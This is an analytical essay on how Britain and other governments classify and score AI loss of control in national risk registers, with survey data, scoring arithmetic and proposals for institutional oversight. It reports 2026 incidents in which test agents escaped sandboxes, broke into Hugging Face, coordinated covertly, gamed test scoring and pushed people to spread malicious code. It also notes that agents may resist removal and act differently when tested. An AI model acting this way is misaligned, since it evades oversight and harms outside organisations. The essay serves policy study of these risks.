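Britain's flood preparations can't show whether listing a hazard leads to preparation, because floods and storms are so frequent that a recent one could nearly always explain new spending. The Cabinet Office does say the government uses the NSRA to plan for floods, and since September 2024 a flood taskforce has brought together ministries, councils and fire services.

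Officials moved water failure into the highest impact band in July 2026, which may provide a cleaner test. The higher score will be a plausible cause if spending on backup supplies now rises sharply before any major failure. If spending rises only after a city has lost its water, the register will have done little more than record the danger.

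## Where governments' risk assessments place AI loss of control

British ministers now describe losing control of AI as a serious national danger, but the public risk register seems to have no scenario for it. The risk has instead appeared on a list from a department that no longer exists, and in response plans that officials are still writing.

### AI enters the register without a score

The 2023 National Risk Register was the first edition to include AI. Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers of automated systems. Officials called AI a chronic risk, and the register no longer scored chronic risks, so AI received no likelihood or impact score.

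AI got a fuller treatment in July 2025, when the UK government gave it four pages in the Chronic Risks Analysis. The entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its main concerns are:

- misuse, including disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and images of child sexual abuse
- biased or harmful outputs, caused by flawed training data or by someone tampering with it
- lost jobs, and the lower income-tax revenue that would follow
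- a few large companies gaining too much power
- an arms race that makes it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse

Loss of control does not appear in the entry. The closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could end up "outpacing safety measures", with no account of what might then go wrong. The entry does cover misalignment in the loosest sense, because it includes bias, which nobody asks a model to have. But it doesn't cover systems that people can't correct or stop.

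The Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't use probabilities, so the difficulty of estimating one can't explain the omission. Officials reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how one risk might affect another, which are methods that suit a hazard with no precedent.

A more likely explanation is that the entry relies on old evidence. Half of its 14 footnotes cite material from 2023, and its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and making pictures. It doesn't mention AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using digital tools and give people much more reason to worry about control than programs that only answer requests.

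The entry aged quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of cyber tasks they could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the 17 months from July 2025 to December 2026 would have multiplied it by

2^(17/5) ≈ 10.6.

The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

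The entry also includes a diagram linking AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, such as organised crime and disinformation. The other two are emergencies, a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The links are only examples, but a planner who relied on them would think that AI causes an emergency only when an attacker uses it.

### The department's own list

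In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that officials kept every risk in the register under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether the next edition would include such scenarios. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

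So a government department had listed the hazard, but a department's list carries fewer known obligations than the national register, as the next table shows.

| | Entry in the national register | The science department's AI risk register | AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A lead department | The department kept the list, but Jarvis named no owners for individual risks. | None named |
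| Scoring | Likelihood and impact on a common scale, with outside experts reviewing the scores | Jarvis gave no scores or method. | None |
| Duties | The lead department must make sure there are plans for response and recovery. | Jarvis mentioned none. | Owners of acute risks must show how AI affects them. |
| Loss of control | No entry of its own | Included | Not mentioned |

In June 2026 another Cabinet Office minister, Angela Eagle, told MPs that the secret National Security Risk Assessment "embeds clear accountability" for lead departments across all its risks, according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). Catastrophic risks have an extra layer of governance. The UK Government reported in 2025 that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had overhauled how each of these risks is governed, under a committee of ministers that oversees resilience.

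The science department's specialists may have studied loss of control more closely than a national entry would require. But nobody can use a list of AI risks to compare loss of control with a pandemic or a flood, and nothing in Jarvis's answer suggests that the health or energy departments had to plan for it.

The duty attached to chronic risks applies only to emergencies that already have an entry, so it doesn't fill this gap. If no department owns loss of control as an emergency, nobody has to work out how progress in AI makes it more likely.

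### What became of the Central AI Risk Function

The Central AI Risk Function, the science department's coordinating office, presumably kept the AI risk register. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control, which gave ministers an obvious opportunity to mention the register.

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, named no mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). He said that AISI was studying whether models could come to evade human control and how prone they were to misaligned actions. AISI was also supporting the Alignment Project, which was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. These are serious efforts to understand and prevent loss of control, but they give a hospital or a power company no guidance on what to do if it happens.

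An MP also asked what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. In his second answer (2026), also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan again relied on AISI. He said it focused on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. He did not mention the AI risk register, although Jarvis had told Parliament about it eight days earlier.

The department itself was abolished that July. This prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords and put Andy Burnham's new government under pressure to explain its plans for AI and science, according to Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. It is unclear whether the Central AI Risk Function survived, or who now keeps the register. Narayan became minister for AI in the new government, but he mentioned neither the function nor the register in his detailed statements to Parliament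 in September and October.

Responsibility for AI now seems to be spread across several departments. Narayan's statements come from the Cabinet Office, his October speech came jointly from the Cabinet Office and the business department, and the digital and culture department is helping to plan for AI incidents. An entry in the national register would probably have survived the upheaval better, because the Cabinet Office keeps the register and would have had to find a new lead department for the risk.

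### What the July 2026 register contains

The 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and none of the additions the government named when it published the current register on 14 July 2026 concerns loss of control. The 2026 register therefore has no separate entry for loss of control, unless officials reworked an existing entry without announcing it. Another entry may mention the hazard in passing, but without scoring it separately. The secret assessment could contain a scenario that the public version omits, although the government has little reason to hide a danger that ministers discuss openly.

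In its guide to the register, the UK government describes AI as a chronic risk that also makes other risks worse, such as cyber attacks, which AI can automate and make easier to launch. The Cabinet Office announced the new cyber entries as a response to more sophisticated and widespread AI. Darren Jones, the minister presenting the register, spoke of the new methods AI offers criminals. In a progress report on resilience published the same day, the Cabinet Office listed AI among longer-term challenges and described dangers to jobs and social trust, including deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

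The entry closest to loss of control is probably the new one on digital resilience failure, such as the accidental IT outage of July 2024. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years and rated its impact "significant". A runaway AI system might do similar damage by disabling the computers that hospitals and banks depend on. Since officials try not to list two risks with the same consequences, they could use this entry as a reason not to add one for loss of control.

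That would repeat the mistake they made when they used flu to represent every pandemic. Engineers can fix a faulty update by removing it, but some AI agents might copy themselves elsewhere or find ways to avoid removal. A plan for restoring computers after an outage could therefore fail if the agent that caused it was still active.

### From MI5's warning to real incidents

In an October 2025 speech, nine months before the 2026 register appeared, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, listed autonomous AI systems that might escape human control among the future risks his service should think about. The speech counts against the simplest version of the complaint that security agencies notice only enemies, though it doesn't show how much work MI5 has done on the subject.

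In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents that summer. Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days. Some agents got around technical controls, and one used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Others reached real systems they were not supposed to reach. Some tried to get people to do things the operators had not intended,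 such as putting malicious code on the internet.

Narayan also gave reasons not to overinterpret these events. They all happened in testing or development, sometimes because researchers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and continued to act as though they were after they reached the real internet. He said existing security controls and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

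That is reassuring only if operators use the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's leading AI companies, and AISI advises ministers on these dangers. Narayan also told Parliament that the organisations affected had met their countries' cyber security standards. The two claims are compatible if the missing safeguards were the ones that should have contained the agents. In that case, a company can meet the required standard and still be harmed because someone else failed to supervise an agent.

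The agents were plainly misaligned, but it is less clear whether people lost control of them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for days, so their operators were not reliably directing them. But people eventually intervened. AISI, for example, stopped all the relevant work when it detected its own incident, then investigated and published the results. These were at most brief, local losses of control, far less severe than having a system that nobody can shut down.

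The incidents still make an entry in a national risk register easier to justify, because a department that proposes one has to cite evidence. Before the summer of 2026, advocates had to rely mainly on laboratory tests and argument. The incidents don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but officials can no longer dismiss the first steps towards one as hypothetical.

### What ministers promised in the autumn

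In the September statement, the government committed £115 million to two programmes as part of its defence investment plan. One is on AI and biological security, and the other is to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how much each would get.

Narayan returned to Parliament on 12 October with more proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he said that officials were working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. He described this work as the "first steps", so the plans were not ready.

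The most developed announcement that day was about defence against hackers. In two pilot projects, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, and the government was extending the programme. This work might also limit the damage a runaway agent could do, since it may break into systems through the same flaws as a criminal.

Narayan also wanted to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to POST, Parliament's research service on science and technology, the bill will update 2018 rules on the security of network and information systems, and it covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen these rules to guard against loss of control, for instance by having organisations identify and report near misses.

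Near-miss reports could be especially useful to a risk register because officials can't count past AI catastrophes. They could instead count the times an agent escaped its limits and study what stopped it. They would have to allow for incomplete reporting, because a company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit has an incentive not to report. A bill about essential services might also be better at getting reports from a hospital that uses an agent than from the company that built it. In October these were still ideas for discussion, and nobody had a duty to report.

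The government's definition of the hazard is also narrow. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. This leaves out passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising those systems. That can happen without any agent breaking a rule, so a system built to detect incidents might never pick it up.

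The same announcement warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. By October ministers were preparing for what would be an acute risk under the government's own definitions, but the register still classed AI as a chronic risk and gave no scenario that planners could use to judge what size of emergency to prepare for. Neither of Narayan's statements mentions adding such a scenario.

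### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

In his October statement, Narayan assigned the wider work on AI's benefits and risks to the AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the Prime Minister. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs the taskforce.

The Cabinet Office's 24 July announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), presented the Taskforce as a way to put AI at the centre of government. Vallance called it a "clear signal" of commitment to the opportunities of AI, science and technology, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026). AI's risks became more prominent over the next three months, as ministers responded to the summer's incidents.

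Direct access to the Prime Minister may help the Taskforce settle disputes between departments. *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) reports that the Taskforce draws on the methods of the Covid-19 taskforce, though it has a chance to prepare, while the government set up the Covid-19 taskforce after the pandemic had begun. But the Taskforce has to promote AI as well as guard against its risks, and the benefits are easier to show a prime minister before the next election.

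Narayan now attends cabinet, which gives AI a senior voice it lacked when he was a junior minister. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued from this that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. By that standard, Britain has made a start with AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, but its job is to test models and advise, not to run the response to a national emergency.

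On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). He also called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will make AI a central focus when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

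In nine months, the danger has gone from an entry on a departmental list to a subject for the Prime Minister. Hazards usually move through the register more slowly, and the incidents did more to speed this one up than any risk assessment. Attention could fade just as quickly, as it did with pandemic flu, unless someone is required to reassess the danger when it is out of the news.

### How other governments classify it

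Other governments also worry about AI, but in the cases below, they or their advisers have either addressed loss of control outside a national risk register or not addressed it at all.

China's government-backed AI standards work covers both loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A new standards road map shows growing concern about both dangers, according to Security Boulevard (2026), which cites a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Standards can reach the companies building AI, which a British register entry does only indirectly, but they don't set out how emergency services should respond if precautions fail.

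The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's cyber security agency (NCSC-IE), is narrower. It supports the use of AI in public bodies and advises them on the cyber security risks of deploying it. Because it covers one kind of risk in one sector, it can't show how Ireland would rank AI against other national dangers. An official could use it when buying an AI system, but it doesn't help with planning for an AI emergency that starts outside the public sector.

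In Australia, researchers made the comparison themselves, using the British method. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that they asked experts to assess five national-scale AI threats, including agents that act unreliably. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had earlier called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until officials had checked which risks existing regulators already covered. The researchers concluded that regulators were handling most AI risks but current measures against the national-security risks were inadequate.

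The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries, classes loss of control as a malfunction, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That category also includes false information and flawed computer code, and is separate from deliberate misuse. The report calls loss of control hypothetical but warns that regaining control could be very costly.

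That classification would affect how British officials handled a new entry. If they classed loss of control as a malfunction, they would estimate its likelihood over five years, and the risk's owner would not need to show that anyone meant harm. If they classed it as a kind of cyber attack, they would estimate its likelihood over two years and start from an attacker's intent, which would be a strange way to assess an AI agent that was trying to pass a test.

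## How AI loss of control scores under risk-register methods

The British register does not score loss of control separately, but outsiders can score it using the register's scales. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy, did this in its AI Legislation Stress Test of August 2025, the exercise described in The Strategist.

### What 64 experts made of five threats

The figures in the table come from *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the charity Good Ancestors to a government consultation on cyber security. Good Ancestors asked 64 experts about five ways general-purpose AI might harm Australia. For each threat, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm within five years, and how severe the harm could be.

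| Threat | Experts who called current measures inadequate | Experts who put the chance of at least moderate harm at 55% or more | Experts who rated the potential harm "significant" or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent does its job badly and hides or invents results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| An agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model | 86% | 52% | 67% |
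| A model helps people hack or build weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| A lab loses control of a model | 93% | 18% | 74% |

"Moderate" harm started at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs. "Significant" harm started at 41 deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

Loss of control ranked as the least likely of the five threats and potentially the worst. The Strategist puts its likelihood at 10–20% within five years. The median expert rated its potential impact as catastrophic, but only 54% chose that band, so the median would have been lower if about three more experts had chosen a lower one.

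The second row of the table is the closest to misalignment. Nearly half of the experts thought agents pursuing unintended goals would more likely than not cause at least moderate harm, but only 9% thought the harm could be catastrophic. So the same experts would give quite different scores to a register entry for "misalignment" and one for "loss of control".

The experts came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release that announced the results. This description doesn't cover how the organisers found the experts or how many people declined. The named contributors include the head of AI safety at a non-profit, a philosopher and a researcher on AI governance.

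The organiser, Good Ancestors, had also coordinated a campaign for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI Act before that year's federal election (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*), and the stress test recommended such an act. People who volunteer for a survey like this are probably more worried about AI than most experts. This bias is likely to be strongest in the answers on current measures, because anyone who wants a new law has a reason to call the existing ones inadequate.

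### Is it comparable to a pandemic?

The Strategist uses the British assessment as a benchmark and concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The two would share a square on the British matrix, because the register rates a pandemic as catastrophic and 5–25% likely over five years, and the Australian survey rated loss of control as catastrophic and 10–20% likely.

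But the survey's two figures describe different events. The 10–20% is the chance of harm above a low threshold, and experts rated the potential severity separately. British officials instead write a reasonable worst-case scenario first and then estimate the chance of that scenario. An AI agent that escaped control and cost Australian companies A$20 million to clean up after would count towards the 10–20%, even though it would be far less severe than a pandemic.

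The word "moderate" adds to the confusion, because it covers events with up to 200 deaths in the British register but only up to 40 in the Australian survey.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how often a harmful loss of control would become a catastrophe. The survey didn't measure this, so the next table uses four possible rates. It assumes a 15% chance of at least moderate harm, the middle of the experts' range.

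| Share of harmful cases that become catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe within five years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8.1% | 4 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.75% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.15% | 1 |

The comparison with a pandemic holds if at least a third of harmful cases would be catastrophic, because a third of 15% is 5%, the bottom of the pandemic's band. The 54% in the top row is the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", not a probability. For most accidents, small cases greatly outnumber large ones, which suggests that the lower rows are more realistic. But some people who worry about loss of control think a system able to escape permanently would rarely stop at minor damage.

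The briefing that Matt Hancock received in 2018 contained the same error about pandemic flu. At its figure of 3% a year, the chance of a flu pandemic of any size within five years is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%,

which is well inside the Australian range for loss of control. Even the mild swine flu pandemic killed about fifty times as many people as the survey's threshold required. So the claim about likelihood is roughly right if a low threshold applies to both hazards. The claim about consequences has much less behind it, because all it establishes is that a median expert could imagine more than 1,000 deaths. The British pandemic scenario is far worse than that.

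The Strategist also claims that all five AI threats exceed traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport. That comparison has the same flaw, because a register scores a particular attack rather than any attack that kills nine people.

### A survey that ties likelihood to severity

A later and larger survey avoided this problem by tying every probability to a stated severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. It had 272 experts and covered 24 AI risks. MIT FutureTech explains alongside the results that, for each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030.

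The threshold for catastrophe was also much higher, at more than a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses. Even so, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. With cost-effective precautions, they still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

On the British matrix, every one of the 24 would score at least 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A minister could hardly use that to decide what to do first. The numbers are also hard to accept together. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

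1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap, so the real implication is weaker than that, but it is still a very gloomy forecast.

The format may partly explain this. An expert who has no idea and spreads the points evenly gives catastrophe 20%, and a few such answers can raise the average even if the true probability is small. The Delphi study's money threshold is also easier to reach than its threshold for deaths, and a market crash could meet it without killing anyone. Equating US$100 billion with a million deaths implies US$100,000 per death, whereas the Australian survey's top band implied A$20 million per death.

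### Accident or attack

Even officials who agreed on a probability could disagree about the score, because the British register uses five years for accidents and two for malicious acts. Suppose that officials believe there is a 10% chance of some stated loss-of-control scenario within five years and that the yearly chance is constant. The chance that it will happen within two years is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(2/5) ≈ 4.1%.

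A score of 3 covers probabilities from 1% to 5%, and a score of 4 covers 5% to 25%, so the same belief about AI loss of control scores 4 if it is classed as an accident and 3 if it is classed as a malicious threat.

| Chance over five years | Chance over two years | Score as an accident | Score as a malicious threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 4.1% | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 8.5% | 4 | 4 |
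| 40% | 18.5% | 5 | 4 |

Any risk with a five-year chance of 5–12% or 25–51% loses a point when officials reclassify it as malicious. The Australian estimate of 10–20% straddles the 12% boundary, so a small disagreement about the number could determine whether reclassification changes the score.

It is doubtful that the yearly chance of AI loss of control is constant. If the underlying yearly risk doubled every year, a 10% chance over five years would mean only about a 1% chance over the first two. Loss of control would then score 4 as an accident and barely 3 as a malicious threat, and slightly faster growth would lower the malicious-threat score to 2.

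A misaligned system doesn't fit either category well. It resembles an accident because no person meant harm, but unlike a burst pipe, it might try to get around attempts to fix it. Engineers who estimate failure rates from past failures assume that the cause doesn't adapt to their repairs, and that assumption may not hold for a misaligned system.

The method for hostile acts deals with this better because it includes the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, both of which officials can test. Its third ingredient, intent, is awkward to apply to AI, but assessors could replace it with propensity, meaning how often a model breaks its limits in tests, and still use the five-year window for accidents. That would be a small change, but the propensity figure would be unreliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

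Some cases would start as an attack and become a loss of control, such as a criminal deliberately releasing a system that nobody can stop. If officials split the risk into two entries, each could score lower than the combined risk. For example, an 8% chance over five years scores 4. If half of that chance comes from mishaps and half from deliberate releases, each entry has about a 4% chance over five years and scores 3, whichever window applies.

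### The American assessment that gave AI no number

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They turned to a research centre that RAND, an American policy institute, runs for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI and five other hazards.

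| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, global devastation about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions happen, less on their global effects |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust in the near term, weaker for later decades |
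| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | No figure, but natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

RAND's summary gives no number for AI or pandemics, and its range for nuclear war is almost as wide as a range can be. Its most precise estimates are for asteroids and volcanoes, which leave traces in rock and don't depend on human decisions. One of those estimates is for supervolcanic eruptions, which Willis and colleagues knew of no credible way to prevent.

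They distinguished two ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe. It could amplify other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, or destabilise institutions and infrastructure and perhaps leave people without power over their own future. They thought the risk depended on human decisions about how to build and use AI, and were too uncertain to say with confidence how much it would change over the next decade.

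The report lists several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including human oversight of high-stakes decisions, monitoring after release and the ability to roll a system back. For response and recovery, however, its entry for AI is "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. The report gives some response and recovery advice for every other hazard, including supervolcanoes.

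That is the weakest part of RAND's treatment, because a hospital that has lost its computers needs paper records even if nobody understands how the agent got in. RAND also recommended making plans once a risk assessment has adequate evidence behind it, which in 2024 was a reason to delay planning for AI. But it recommended adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve, which was a reason to start. The agent incidents of 2026 have since made some of the pathways much less speculative.

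### Scoring a danger without a precedent

People disagree about whether officials should put any number on loss of control, and RAND has good reasons for its reticence. Nobody can count past catastrophes of this kind, and the probability depends on what governments and companies do next, partly in response to the estimate itself. Specialists also disagree about the timescale. Among the 96 experts who worked on the first International AI Safety Report, some thought the worst risks were decades away and others expected them much sooner, according to Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report*.

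Averaging such views can produce a figure that nobody believes. If half of a panel puts the five-year chance at 0.5% and the other half puts it at 20%, the average is about 10%. That scores 4, although the first half's estimate would score 2.

People can also read too much into numerical estimates. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares expert forecasts of AI risk with aviation and equates the risk to five Dreamliner crashes a day. The comparison is memorable, but steady daily crashes are a poor model of a danger that may kill nobody for years and then a great many people at once.

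Governments need to estimate the probability of losing control of AI if they want to enforce a limit on it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that they should set strict risk thresholds for advanced AI, as they do for other high-risk technologies, and names loss of control as one of the dangers. A hazard without a score also drops off the risk matrix, as antimicrobial resistance did.

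Registers do not consistently require a precedent. British officials already score new kinds of attack by judging an enemy's intent, which, like AI loss of control, depends on human decisions. If an informed guess is enough to score an attack by a hostile state, it is hard to see why a hazard with no enemy should need better evidence.

Much of the disagreement over probability also doesn't affect whether loss of control belongs on the register. Under the older British guidance, a risk needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. Even a 0.1% chance over five years is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twenty times that minimum. Officials would need evidence for the 0.1% figure, but they could list the risk without deciding between 0.1% and 20%.

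Ranges suit this situation better than single numbers, and the British matrix already uses lines to show uncertainty. A range can also be enough to decide whether to fund a plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan for restoring essential services costs £50 million and would avoid £5 billion of damage if an AI agent got out of control in the next five years. The plan pays for itself if the chance of that happening is above 1%, so a sceptic who puts it at 2% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% should both support it. If the plan cost £500 million, the break-even point would be 10%, and their disagreement about the probability would affect the decision.

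Officials can sometimes avoid estimating the absolute probability of a catastrophe. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts on which measures would most reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people can agree that a measure would halve the risk without agreeing on how large the risk is. Such relative estimates can help a department choose between AI policies, but not decide whether the next pound should go to AI or to flood defences.

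Several scenarios for each risk, an option the Cabinet Office is already reviewing, would deal with the mismatch in the Australian survey, because each severity would have its own likelihood. The entries might look like this, with invented ranges:

| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood over five years | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and disrupts a few organisations for days | Limited | Over 25% | 5 | Incident and near-miss reports |
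| An agent spreads between networks and disables essential services for weeks | Significant | 1–15% | 3–4 | Tests of whether agents can copy themselves and resist removal |
| People permanently lose the ability to correct or stop the most capable systems | Catastrophic | 0.1–10% | 1–4 | Expert forecasts and argument |

Officials could check the top row against events within a year or two and revise the middle row as test results came in. The bottom row would still depend mostly on judgment, but officials could at least see its long range beside the others.

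Multiple scenarios have drawbacks. Each needs staff, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat lacked when it planned for pandemics. Planners might also prepare only for the small, well-documented case, as they did with new diseases other than flu. And experts disagree about whether the third scenario is too unlikely to count as a reasonable worst case, so officials could drop it without settling the argument.

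All three scenarios are also sudden events. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND assessment, said at an event reported in a RAND newsletter that his own worry was "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", as with climate change. Passive loss of control would look like this, so a five-year probability would measure it badly. Officials could instead track how many important decisions people still review, and how long an organisation could keep working with its AI systems switched off.

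## Whether these devices could give AI misalignment bureaucratic standing

A dissent office inside an intelligence agency, a red team that writes for ministers, or a scored risk register entry with an owner could give AI misalignment a formal place in government. To compare them, suppose a country's intelligence agency tells ministers, "A rival is ahead in AI, so we must speed up."

### What the estimate takes for granted

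The sentence combines four claims:

1. The rival is ahead.
2. Its lead would seriously harm the country.
3. Speeding up would shrink that lead.
4. The harm avoided would outweigh the dangers of haste, including the danger that the country's own AI systems misbehave.

Intelligence analysts study rivals, so they can judge how far ahead a rival is, what it might do with its lead and whether it would speed up in response. But nobody in their agency is assigned to judge the country's own AI systems. Misalignment affects only the claim about haste, which the analysts have probably never written down.

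Governments do hear arguments for seeking a lead in powerful AI. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay opposing such arguments, describes an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear lead, even a temporary one. It argues that if the United States and China race, only the machines will win. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain years before AI matches human abilities.

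### A dissent office inside an intelligence agency

A devil's advocate would dispute the estimate's headline by arguing that the rival is behind. The advocate might show that the rival's best results come from tests it designed itself, or that it lacks chips. This paper could be valuable, but ministers would learn nothing about misalignment from it, even if it persuaded them.

Alternative thinking, in which staff look for what an argument leaves out, would work better. The office might write: "The rival is ahead partly because it skips safety tests that we still run. If we skip them too, we will have less control over our own systems, and the rival may speed up again."

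The agency's analysts, its chief and perhaps a minister would read this paper. If the agency had a rule requiring a reply, the head of analysis could fairly answer that domestic AI systems are outside his remit, and the matter would probably end there.

The devil's-advocate office would therefore be responsible for challenging estimates but not for managing the risk of misalignment, and would return to misalignment only when another estimate happened to touch on it. It might be most useful in a narrower role that suits an intelligence agency, questioning what the analysts believe about the rival's safety practices and likely reaction.

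### A red team that writes for ministers

A red team working for ministers could challenge the decision to speed up as well as the intelligence behind it. If the government followed Hallett's advice, the team's members would be outsiders, and only some of them would be AI specialists.

A ministerial red team would test the government's plan, drawing on the results of AI companies' own red-teaming. A company's testers attack a model to find out, for example, whether it can escape a test environment. The ministerial team would ask who would notice an escape, whether the company would tell the government, and which minister could order a shutdown.

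Before ministers approved money to speed up, the team might send them two pages of questions. Which safety tests would the faster schedule leave out? Who can switch the new systems off, and have they practised? What evidence would persuade the government to slow down again? The minister requesting the money would have to answer in writing before receiving it.

A similar American proposal, the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, recommends that people and AI tools look for weaknesses in draft technology policies before the government adopts them, and cites the CIA's Red Cell as a model. But the weaknesses it describes are ones that hostile states and groups could exploit. A team looking for these would probably ask whether the rival could steal the faster models, but might never consider whether the models would obey their own operators.

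A ministerial team could be backed by a stronger duty to respond than an office inside an agency, because its readers make the decision. But the team would have no lasting responsibility for any risk, so once the minister had answered, it would move on to floods or pandemics, and nobody would have to reassess misalignment the following year.

### A scored entry with an owner

An entry in the risk register would describe a scenario, such as an AI agent that spreads between networks and disables essential services for weeks, and list its likelihood, impact and lead department. It would not contradict the claim that the rival is ahead.

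A risk register scenario would have to be about loss of control, with misalignment as one cause. Misalignment ranges from a chatbot that flatters its users to a system that resists shutdown, so officials could not give it one meaningful score.

The entry could affect the decision to speed up if the owner had to say how the decision would change the score. Suppose the owner puts the scenario's likelihood at 4% over five years and thinks halving the time for safety tests would raise it to 6% (both figures are invented). On the British scale, the likelihood score would rise from 3 to 4. Ministers could still choose to speed up, but they would have a written estimate of the added risk.

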